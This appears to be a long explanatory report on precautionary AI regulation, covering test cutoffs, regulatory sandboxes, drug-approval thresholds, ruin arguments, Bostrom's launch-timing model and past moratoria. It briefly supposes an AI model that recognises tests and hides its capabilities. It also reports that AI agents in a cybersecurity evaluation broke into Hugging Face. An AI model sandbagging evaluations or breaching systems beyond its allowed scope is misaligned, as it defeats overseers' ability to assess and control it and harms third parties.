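Most tests give a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score is bad enough to justify a halt. A low cutoff catches more harmful technologies and flags more safe ones. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s to study how well people and machines pick out a signal from noise, identifies the best cutoff. It is the score at which

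P(score | harmful) ÷ P(score | safe) = (share safe ÷ share harmful) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The left side is how much more likely a harmful technology is than a safe one to get that score. On the right, the cost of a false alarm is how much worse it is to halt a safe technology than to permit it, and the cost of a miss is how much worse it is to permit a harmful technology than to halt it.

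In the example, the right side is 99/L. If L is 99, officials should halt any technology whose score is more likely to come from a harmful technology than from a safe one. If L is 990, they should halt it even when the score is up to ten times as likely to come from a safe technology as from a harmful one.

Economists and philosophers have applied the theory to precaution, where the quality of present science turns out to matter as much as the costs. Suppose the scores of safe technologies form a bell curve around 0, the scores of harmful ones form an identical curve around d, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The best cutoff is then

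d/2 + ln(99/L) ÷ d

When science can barely tell safe from harmful, d is small, and dividing by it pushes the cutoff far up or far down. The test in the example corresponds to a d of about 2.1. If someone picked one harmful and one safe technology at random, the harmful one would have the higher score 93% of the time. With a d of 0.5, this would happen only 64% of the time. The best cutoffs for the two tests give these results:

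| Cost of a miss | Weak test (d = 0.5): safe halted | Weak test: harmful halted | Good test (d = 2.1): safe halted | Good test: harmful halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.4% | 2% | 5% | 69% |
| 300 | 98% | 99% | 29% | 94% |

With the weak test, a regulator who rates the harm of a miss at 30 should permit nearly everything, and one who rates it at 300 should halt nearly everything. Hardly any test result would change either decision, so waiting for conclusive evidence is pointless in both cases. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, under which states may not use uncertainty as a reason for delay, makes good sense when the best policy is always to halt, and the innovation principle makes equally good sense when it is always to permit.

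In the middle zone between the extremes, the right decision depends on the evidence. With the good test, the same two regulators look at the scores and disagree only about borderline cases. Monitoring a technology and collecting more evidence before deciding is worthwhile in that zone.

This also helps explain why debates about AI become polarised. People who distrust the available science treat every test as weak, so a tenfold disagreement about costs turns into total disagreement about policy. Better tests, if people trusted them, would bring the two sides closer without changing what either cares about.

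The argument for halting everything is weaker if officials can move the test's cutoff. At an L of 1,000, halting everything has an expected cost of 990, compared with 2,099 for the fixed test. Lowering the cutoff until the test flags about half of the safe technologies reduces the test's expected cost to about 663. Even at an L of 100,000, the best cutoff would let about 14 of the 990 safe technologies through. Under these assumptions, a blanket halt is never the best policy as long as both costs are finite and the test provides some information, though it may come so close that the difference doesn't matter.

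The result assumes that scores follow a bell curve even at the very low end, so that harmful technologies almost never score there. But an AI model that recognises a test and hides what it can do might score as low as a harmless one. No cutoff would catch it, and if such models were common, halting everything would again be the policy with the lowest expected loss when L is high enough.

Someone who considers a disaster infinitely bad will always choose to halt, and someone who rejects any restriction on innovation will always choose to permit. The formula can't help them agree, because neither will accept a trade-off.

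### The costs depend on the remedy

Officials have options besides halting a technology, and each has its own error costs. Suppose they could require monitoring and a slow release, which costs a tenth as much as a halt when the technology is safe and prevents 90% of the damage when it is harmful. Applied to all 1,000 technologies, this would cost 99 + L. For any L, that is less than the cost of halting the technologies that fail the test. If L is below 891, it is also less than the cost of halting everything. So applying a low-cost precaution to every technology can be better than halting a few, provided that the precaution works nearly as well as a halt.

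Halting a harmful technology also usually has drawbacks. When governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer, manufacturers replaced them with chemicals that cost more, and some of these turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Such drawbacks make a false alarm more harmful and a correct halt less beneficial, and both effects favour permission.

### Regulatory sandboxes

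A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company offers a new product to real users under limits that a regulator sets. Authorities may suspend some legal requirements during the trial, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The UK's Financial Conduct Authority popularised the term when it opened a sandbox for financial firms in 2016, and by 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 financial sandboxes in 57 countries. The trials usually last about six months.

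A sandbox keeps a decision in the middle zone. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot that recommends doses, and releasing a bad one nationwide would cause a loss of 300 units. In a trial with a few dozen patients and a pharmacist who checks every answer, the loss might be 3. That is well below 12, so the regulator can allow the trial without testing the chatbot first. The trial gives the regulator a much better idea of how often the chatbot is wrong, which it can use to decide about the nationwide release. In 2024, Britain's medicines regulator opened AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices.

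The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox. The original deadline was August 2026, but an amendment moved it to 2 August 2027 and allowed the EU's AI Office to open its own sandbox (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). In September 2026 the European Commission also proposed a recommendation on sandboxes in general, which *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The member states agreed on common principles in December.

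EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) argues that the AI Act makes the regulatory environment less stable by allowing perpetual experiment. Companies that must decide years ahead whether to buy computers would rather know the rules in advance.

Sandboxes suit a single application much better than a general-purpose model. To estimate the harm from error with the hospital chatbot, the regulator has to consider wrong doses and the patients who might receive them. A general-purpose model can write software, give medical advice and operate other programs, and some of its users will be careless or malicious. Nobody can list all its uses, so nobody can make the estimates the formula requires of the harm from permitting or halting the model.

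Limiting the number of users also gives less protection when a single user in a small trial could do serious harm, for example by using the model to design a dangerous virus or by copying the model and publishing it. Testers can also lose control of a trial. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The EU supervises the most advanced models differently. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that Brussels has had the power to demand access to these models since 2 August 2026, and that 36 people work in the unit that evaluates them. A chatbot built on one of these models can still go through a sandbox because its use is fixed, but a successful trial is evidence only about the chatbot.

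### How strict should drug approval be?

US drug regulators apply one standard of proof to a very large number of decisions. They conventionally accept a 2.5% chance that a drug that does not work will pass a given trial, which is the usual 5% standard restricted to results that favour the drug. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* whether this threshold suits every disease. In their study, a miss is the approval of a useless drug that has side effects, and a false alarm is the rejection of a drug that works.

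Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) had set out the method in a working paper with the same title. They assumed that a new drug is equally likely to work or to have nothing but side effects. On a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death), they put the harm of a useless drug at 0.07 per patient, the average burden of the side effects of medical treatment in the United States. The harm of rejecting a working drug depends on how bad the disease is, which they measured as

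(deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people with the disease)

They also counted harm during the trial, since some participants take a useless drug and a longer trial makes everyone else wait for a good one. They then calculated the trial size and threshold that would minimize expected harm for 25 leading causes of death.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
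|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Breast cancer | 0.05 | 1.4% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The usual 2.5% threshold was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five, which include diabetes and chronic kidney disease. Most people with pancreatic cancer die soon and have no good alternative treatment, so they lose little by trying a useless drug and a great deal by missing a good one. Prostate cancer has a low severity because treatments for it already exist. The final version by Isakov and his colleagues has similar figures, with 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

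Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards to find the disease for which the usual standard would be ideal. For a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works, that disease would have about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02, making it rarer and milder than any of the seven in the table. The same method is useful in arguments about AI. Someone who prefers a blanket halt over a test with known error rates has implicitly assumed that a miss would do at least a certain amount of damage, and can be asked to defend that number.

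The best threshold depends heavily on the base rate. If the chance that a new drug for pancreatic cancer works is 60% instead of 50%, the best threshold rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. In similar calculations for brain cancer trials, the best threshold is 48% if 65% of candidate drugs are useless and 19% if 80% are.

The base rate can also change in response to the rule. If regulators accepted weaker evidence for pancreatic cancer drugs, companies would probably submit more drugs that had little chance of working. The share of useless drugs would rise, and the best threshold would be stricter than the one the regulators chose. Montazerhodjat and Lo's calculation holds that share fixed. A rule for AI would affect what developers submit in the same way, which is a reason to treat past base rates as provisional.

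The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since relaxed its standard, though not disease by disease. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026), two of the agency's leaders made one trial plus confirmatory evidence the default. The old requirement of two successful trials was meant to guard against drugs that pass by luck, according to Eyewire's *FDA officially shifts to one trial standard for new drug approvals*. If each trial passes 2.5% of useless drugs and the results are independent, about one useless drug in 1,600 passes both trials, compared with one in 40 for a single trial.

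The FDA's shift to a single pivotal trial for most drugs is a smaller change than it sounds, because the confirmatory evidence will stop some useless drugs, and BioPharma Dive reported that more than half of the 49 new medicines in 2020 had only one such trial anyway. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, Al-Faruque (2026) reports that former officials raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

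The agency has also drafted guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine trial results with earlier evidence. But *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes that the draft's first approach to trial design is still to calibrate the trial to a rate of false approvals.

### What nobody knows about AI

Drug regulators have decades of trial results from which to estimate base rates. For AI, all the inputs are uncertain, and the verdict is very sensitive to some of them. If the number of harmful technologies in the original example changes and everything else stays the same, the ranges become:

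| Harmful technologies per 1,000 | Permit everything if L is below | Use the test if L is between | Halt everything if L is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 125 and 4,496 | 4,496 |
| 10 | 12 | 12 and 446 | 446 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 1.1 and 41 | 41 |

If the loss from a miss (L) is 100, the best policy is to permit everything when 1 in 1,000 technologies is harmful, use the test when 10 in 1,000 are, and halt everything when 100 in 1,000 are. In every row, the test is best over a 36-fold range of L. The base rate moves this range up or down without changing its width, which depends on the quality of the test. A test that caught 95% of harmful technologies and flagged 5% of safe ones would be best over a 361-fold range, while one that caught 60% and flagged 40% would be best over a range of just over twofold.

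People often disagree widely about the risks of advanced AI. One person might put the chance that a new system is catastrophic at 1 in 10,000, and another at 1 in 10. Their estimates differ a thousandfold, even before they consider how bad a catastrophe would be. Both can apply the same formula correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

The harm from a miss is no better known. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) notes that a failure in an AI system connected to critical infrastructure could spread quickly to other systems that people's safety depends on, so cost-benefit analysis can sometimes favour precaution. An estimate of the harm based on one isolated system would be too low.

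A lack of expert consensus that AI threatens human existence does not mean the probability is zero. If half the experts put the chance at 2% and half put it at zero, a regulator who trusted both groups equally would use 1%. Some critics of regulation instead fill in the missing numbers by treating the benefits as certain and the danger as unproven. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who contrasts the "certainty of substantial benefits" with the lack of such a consensus.

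The opposite way to fill the gap is to assume that surprises are usually bad. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses the argument that, if they are, an analysis of known risks alone will underestimate the losses from the less familiar option. Under the condition it gives, officials should choose the familiar option if the weight they give to unforeseen outcomes, multiplied by the extra loss in those outcomes, exceeds the unfamiliar option's advantage in foreseen outcomes. For the invented regulator who expected a net gain of 50 units from a model, a weight of 1% on unforeseen outcomes would justify refusal if the average loss in them was more than 5,000. But nobody has a good way of choosing the weight, and new medicines and crops can bring pleasant surprises too.

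The quality of the tests is perhaps the hardest input to estimate. To learn that a test catches 8 out of 10 harmful technologies, someone has to know which 10 were harmful. Developers can check a dosing chatbot against thousands of prescriptions with known answers. But no one can check a test for catastrophic danger against known cases, because there is no set of AI systems known to have caused a catastrophe.

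The arithmetic therefore gives fairly firm answers for narrow AI systems and very weak ones for the most advanced general-purpose models. That is a reason not to put them under the same rule. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 technologies are narrow systems, of which 1 is harmful at a cost of 10, and the other 100 are advanced models, of which 9 are harmful at a cost of 1,000 each. If one policy has to cover all of them, halting everything is the cheapest of the three, at 990. But if officials permit all the narrow systems and halt all the advanced ones, the cost is 10 for the single miss and 91 for the false alarms:

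10 + 91 = 101

The advantage over a blanket halt depends on sorting the systems correctly. If a single harmful advanced model were misclassified as narrow, it would add 1,000 to the total loss, making it larger than under the blanket halt.

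## Does counting across cases still work when one mistake could be final?

A regulator who approves many products can often accept more risk in each than someone who makes a single decision, because the gains from some products make up for the losses from others. That holds as long as people survive every loss. If a mistake caused human extinction, there would be no later cases to make up for it.

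### Why a policy can take more risk than a single decision

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described a bet he offered some colleagues at lunch. Whoever accepted would call a coin toss, winning $200 if the call was right and losing $100 if it was wrong. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to make 100 such bets.

The 100 bets are attractive. They bring in $5,000 on average, and the colleague would lose money overall only if he won 33 or fewer, which has a chance of about 1 in 2,300. But Samuelson thought the colleague was making a mistake, because each extra bet increases the amount at risk, up to a worst-case loss of $10,000. Samuelson also showed that someone who would refuse a single bet at any level of wealth the earlier tosses could leave them with should refuse the whole series. After 99 tosses, such a person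 would turn down the hundredth. The 99th is then in effect the last, so they would turn it down too, and the same reasoning leads back to the first toss.

Many economists have since drawn the opposite lesson, that the mistake was refusing the single bet. They use the term narrow bracketing for deciding on each risk separately when several could be considered together. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 150 people to imagine facing two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people, 73%, took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% gambled on the gain and took the sure loss, although that pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a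 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the gamble wins or loses.

The economist Richard Thaler tells a similar story in *Misbehaving*. He asked 23 executives at one company whether they would take on a project with an even chance of earning $2 million or losing $1 million. Three said yes. Their chief executive wanted all 23 projects, which would earn $11.5 million on average with less than a 5% chance of an overall loss. A regulator of narrow AI products is in the chief executive's position. If it judged each weather model or dosing chatbot as if it were the only one, it would reject too many.

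### When a loss ends the series

The colleague's 100 bets are attractive only if he can pay for his early losses. Suppose he has just $100 and cannot borrow. He either loses it on the first toss or wins and holds $300, in which case he goes broke only if his money later falls by $100 three times over. The chance q that he eventually goes broke is therefore

q = ½ + ½q³

which gives a q of about 62%. If he starts with $1,000, it is below 1%. The same excellent bet ruins him more often than not when one loss can take everything he has.

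With extinction, no starting wealth is large enough. If people repeatedly accept an independent chance p of extinction, the chance that it happens at some point in n decisions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 1% risk accepted 100 times, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Risk accepted each time | After 10 decisions | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
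| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

This can make a stricter rule better even if every permission looks worthwhile when officials consider it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world is worth 80 units now, and that each new technology adds 1 unit but brings a 1% chance of extinction. After one permission the expected value is 0.99 × 81, or 80.2, a small improvement. After 100 permissions the world would be worth 180 units if it survived, but its expected value would be 0.37 × 180, or about 66. Officials would do best to stop after 19 permissions, when the expected value is 81.8.

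An official who recalculated the stakes each time would also stop there, because by then the world is worth 99 units and a 1% chance of losing it cancels out the next benefit. The mistake is to treat the first approval as a precedent for the other 99. A limit on the risk of each technology doesn't prevent this mistake unless whoever sets it knows roughly how many technologies there will be.

The 63% also depends on the risks being independent. Suppose experts are 99% sure that a whole class of AI models is harmless, but think there is a 1% chance that every model in it would kill everyone. Training 100 of them then carries a total risk of 1%, since either the first is fatal or none is. Real cases probably fall between these extremes, because successive models share some dangers and add new ones as they become more capable.

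Some proposals for AI would limit risk over time instead of per decision. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) discusses one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which would cap the existential risk from each leading company at, for example, 1% a month. A company that stayed at that cap would create a risk of about 11% over a year. Three such companies would together create a risk of about 30% over the year if their risks were independent.

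Gan distinguishes the risk from each month a model is in use from the risk of each advance to a stronger model. Going more slowly adds months of use without changing the risk of each advance, so it reduces the total risk only if researchers use the time to make the models safer. In Gan's main scenario, which takes its figures from the AI Futures Project's judgments, development at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. A company that did safety research first and followed the same path up to a year later could reduce this to 8%. But this result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

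### The argument from ruin

Taleb and his co-authors define ruin as a loss from which a system cannot recover, such as a gambler losing their last dollar or a species going extinct. Taking a small risk of ruin may seem reasonable once, but the same reasoning will justify taking the next one, and with enough repetitions ruin becomes practically certain. They conclude that people should treat total ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it. They add that a harm that lasts forever is infinite, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit.

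They limit this rule to harms that can spread through a whole system and in which one event can outweigh all the others, as in a pandemic or a financial crisis. Heart attacks don't qualify because no single day could account for most of a year's deaths, and crossing the road doesn't qualify because one pedestrian's death doesn't spread to others. They accept a small amount of nuclear power because they expect an accident to stay local. But they would severely restrict genetically modified crops, which can cross-breed with wild plants and which people eat all over the world.

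They also argue that scepticism about forecasts is a reason for caution. If climate models are unreliable, both extreme and very mild warming are more likely than the models imply. Only extreme warming can cause ruin, so greater uncertainty increases the danger. Likewise, someone who thinks forecasts of AI disaster are worthless could not use them to show that the risk is small.

One weakness is that ruin becomes certain only if the risk doesn't shrink quickly enough. If the first AI system carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 2% however many systems developers build. A rule could therefore require every new generation of models to be much safer than the last. Such a rule would be hard to meet, because the new models would also be more powerful, but it would permit far more than a rule against any risk at all.

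The claim that ruin is infinitely bad raises a different problem. Humanity could stop developing AI and still die out from an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or an asteroid. If extinction is infinitely bad and every option carries some chance of it, every option has the same infinite expected loss. To choose between them, officials would have to estimate which one makes extinction least likely, and if advanced AI would help prevent pandemics and wars, that option might be to build it.

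Taleb and his co-authors would reply that nature has survived billions of years of small variations, and new technology has no such record. They prefer removing a source of danger to adding a remedy, because the remedy may bring systemic risks of its own. This preference supports stopping the training of dangerous models more than it supports building an AI system to protect people from other threats. But nature's long record provides little evidence about nuclear or biological weapons, and a worldwide system for policing computers would itself be a large addition.

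Genetically modified crops show how much depends on deciding which dangers are systemic. By 2014 farmers had planted these crops widely for years, and most scientists considered them safe to eat. Taleb and his co-authors answer that surviving several rounds of Russian roulette doesn't make the game safe, and that such evidence would matter only after a very long history. That is true of a small risk of ruin, but it also means that once officials classify a technology as a systemic danger, almost no evidence could change that classification within a human lifetime.

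### Invented threats

A rule against any possible catastrophe, however unlikely, would also halt nearly everything. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson compared such a rule with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. A standard reply to Pascal is that some other god might punish believers. Manson similarly argued that for any catastrophe an activity might cause, we can imagine another that the precaution might cause. Cutting carbon emissions, for example, could wreck the economy and lead to a nuclear war. If a mere possibility is enough, the rule forbids both the activity and the precaution, as in Sunstein's objection.

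Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007, shows how people could exploit such a rule. In a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a magical reward. Pascal doesn't believe him. But the mugger can always promise a reward large enough to outweigh Pascal's doubts, so if Pascal goes by expected value, he must hand over the wallet.

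An agency whose published rule requires it to act on any threat of extinction can't ignore an absurd one, as an individual official could, so a company could stop a competitor's product by describing how it might end the world. The more often this worked, the more threats people would invent, and the smaller the share of real ones would become. The strict halting rule is even easier to abuse, because the competitor cannot prove that an invented threat is impossible, so the objector doesn't need to show that it is possible.

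Large enough stakes cause problems even when nobody is lying. In 2013 Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 times as much as a million lives, because so many people could live in the future. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls writing in a 2016 book that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking this literally. A government that did could justify almost any sacrifice by claiming it would reduce the risk of extinction by a tiny amount.

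### Ignoring very small probabilities

The obvious remedy is a probability floor, a level below which people treat a risk as zero. The French naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000 in 1777, because a man of 56 had roughly that chance of dying within a day, and such men ignore it. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defended a floor in 2019, put his own at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is 200 billion times lower. No experiment could determine which is right.

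Whether a risk falls below a floor also depends on how people describe it. Suppose the floor is 0.01% and an AI system has a 1% chance of causing extinction. An analyst could divide this risk into 1,000 more specific scenarios, each with a probability of 0.001%, and dismiss them all. Officials can avoid this by applying the floor to the system's total chance of causing extinction. But small risks from many systems can add up to a large one, as Stefánsson pointed out.

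The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every policy on tiny probabilities has some strange results. Suppose each danger in a series is 1% less likely than the one before and a thousand times as harmful. Most people would fear each danger more than the last, because the harm grows so much and the probability barely falls. If they follow the series far enough, they must fear an almost impossible catastrophe more than a likely and very serious one. To avoid that, they have to either accept circular preferences or say that at some point a thousandfold increase in harm no longer makes up for a 1% drop in probability, which is what setting a probability floor does.

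These puzzles are less relevant to AI than they may seem, because many experts' estimates of the risk are not tiny. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. Klainerman (2026) cites some higher estimates in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a date.

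These are personal judgments, and they could all be badly wrong. But a critic who wants to dismiss them has to explain why they are wrong, because if we ignored every risk of 5% or less, we would also ignore the risk of a car crash that justifies wearing a seat belt.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Some writers think the possibility of extinction puts AI outside ordinary policy analysis. *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* opposes this view and traces it to *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 essay in which Bostrom stressed how many people could live in the future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when AI should arrive under a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people alive now.

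Others have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, but Bostrom thinks it is more like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. A roulette player can stay healthy by not playing, whereas the patient will soon die without surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without it. If it goes well, they will have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, and so about 1,400 years. Launching with a probability x of killing everyone raises average life expectancy if

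(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

In a more realistic model, safety research lowers the risk while people wait, but some of them die in the meantime. Bostrom's best waiting times, which he calls optimal delays, depend on the risk at the start and on how quickly it falls:

| Fall in risk per year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
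|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

The percentages in the left column are relative, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% to 18%. The published table has 14.3 years instead of 31. A reader recomputed the figure in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and found the error, and Bostrom's own formula gives 31.

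Rearranging that formula shows how much risk remains at the best moment to launch:

risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ is the rate after success (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 1% a year, people should launch when it is down to 69%. If it falls by 10% a year, they should wait until it is about 19%, and if it falls by 50% a year, until it is about 3%.

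Bostrom then changes the model's assumptions, some in ways that favor waiting and others in ways that favor launching sooner. If people value future years 3% less for each year they have to wait for them, never launching becomes the best choice when the risk starts at 50% and never falls. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, launching at once is best again. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the finished system. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that stage quickly and then slow down before launch. In eight scenarios with a starting risk of 20%, the best pause between finishing the system and launching it lasts from zero to 1.3 years.

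Bostrom also includes safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. Instead of a fixed launch date, the best plan is then a policy of launching early if the system keeps passing and continuing to work on it if it keeps failing. This policy still covers only one launch. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy recommendation, and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

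### Replies to Bostrom

Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and ignores much of what living people want. They may care about their grandchildren's descendants, or simply not want humanity to end. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, but concludes that it roughly cancels out because the young and the old care about each other. Häggström also thinks nobody should take such a step without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, which means putting forward a bold conclusion and retreating to a modest one when challenged.

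Bostrom answered similar complaints in the online discussion. He thinks the person-affecting view is worth working out separately because it may be one part of a more plausible morality, though it is not his final position. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. His critics replied that few politicians would be indifferent to extinction even if everyone alive could first have a long and happy life.

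His results also change a lot if people care even a little about future generations. In the same discussion, a reader recalculated the best delays for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy to help future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 8 months to 11 years. These people would still have a life expectancy of about 1,000 years, and their best delay is at least four years under every assumption in the table above.

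Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could also stand for the share of the population that dies. A launch that killed 96% of people and let the other 4% live for 1,400 years would then count as an improvement in the simplest version, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Most people would call that monstrous. This result comes from adding up years of life without regard to who gets them.

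### The surgery argument as a rule

The patient in Bostrom's comparison has one operation, and his model covers one launch. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the discussion took place, asked what would have happened if every earlier generation had reasoned the same way. Each would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Under the simplest model, a medieval ruler should have accepted an elixir with a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 97% chance of killing them all. Everyone born since, none of whom had a say in the choice, would then almost certainly never have existed.

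Bostrom could answer that nobody in the Middle Ages had such an elixir, and that a gamble of this size happens only once. If it succeeds, people have 1,400 years to lose, so they have much less reason to gamble again. This is a good answer for gambles that would end ageing, but not for smaller gains. Suppose that people have 40 years left, and that each of five technologies extends their remaining lives by half but has a one in three chance of killing everyone. They break even on the first, because two thirds of 60 years is 40, and on each later one for the same reason. After all five, the survivors would have about 300 years each, and expected remaining life, counting the chance of extinction, would still be 40 years. The chance that anyone survived would be 13%.

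A general rule would also have to specify whose risk estimate counts. If every developer may launch as soon as it believes the risk is below 19%, the most optimistic developer decides for everyone, even if all the others think the risk is 60%. The result also depends on who makes the decision because, as Bostrom points out, old and sick people have more reason to accept a launch than healthy young ones.

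Repeated delays can add up to a large loss, just as repeated risks can. Bostrom worries that whenever a launch date arrives, people will decide to wait a little longer, until a temporary pause has become permanent. About 62 million people die during each extra year spent making AI safer. At the death rate in his model, 63% of the people alive today would be dead after 40 years of such decisions. Accepting a 1% risk of extinction 100 times also gives a 63% chance of extinction. Whether the two losses are comparable depends on whether people not yet born count, because billions of people would still be alive after 40 years of waiting but none after extinction.

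## Were past moratoria lifted when their conditions were met?

Scientists and governments have declared many moratoria, meaning halts they described as temporary, and these offer some evidence about Bostrom's worry that people will keep extending a pause until it becomes permanent. In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, which Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett divided past moratoria into those that were soon lifted and those that became lasting bans.

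Barnett's examples of short moratoria are the 1974 halt to some genetic engineering experiments, the 2014 halt to US funding for experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and the US Food and Drug Administration's partial halt to consumer genetic tests in 2013. His examples of lasting bans are those on above-ground nuclear tests, human cloning, and editing genes that children inherit. He feared that an AI moratorium would last by default because nobody can prove a new system safe in the strict sense.

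### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow this recombinant DNA in bacteria. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two types of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one type put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into plasmids, small pieces of DNA that copy themselves. The other joined plasmids or similar DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. Nobody had shown that either type had harmed anyone.

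The voluntary halt was to last until an international conference had assessed the risks, as *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* recounts. About 150 scientists held that conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They recommended matching each experiment's containment to its hypothetical risk, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Containment could be physical, such as a sealed laboratory, or biological, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside one. Most of the work could then resume, though the scientists agreed to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded.

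The release condition was therefore met within seven months, but it required only a meeting. The scientists at Asilomar had little new evidence about the hazards, which came later from laboratories working under the guidelines. Officials had no clear procedure for revising the 1976 rules and changed them slowly at first, but relaxed them rapidly in the early 1980s. By then laboratories had years of experience and the feared dangers had not appeared, as Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) describes. The strict halting rule would have kept those laboratories closed, because nobody in 1975 could have proven the experiments safe.

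The guidelines did not settle the matter in Cambridge, Massachusetts. On the day NIH issued them, the city council held a heated televised meeting about a total ban, which would have covered Harvard and MIT. The council instead halted the riskier experiments for three months, later extended the halt, and appointed a board of residents to study the question. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards, and the council agreed the next month.

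### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus or other pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily, so that scientists can study how it might evolve. In October 2014, after government laboratories mishandled samples of anthrax, bird flu and smallpox, the US government stopped new funding for such experiments on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. The pause was to end when officials adopted a new policy for reviewing proposals.

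NIH resumed funding for gain-of-function research in December 2017, after a pause of three years and two months. A multidisciplinary group in the Department of Health and Human Services began to examine risky proposals before NIH could fund them. NIH's director, Francis Collins, justified the change by saying the research was valuable in preparing for dangerous pathogens, according to The Verge Today (2017). The experiments were no safer than in 2014. By early 2019 the department had approved resuming work on modified bird flu viruses in two laboratories.

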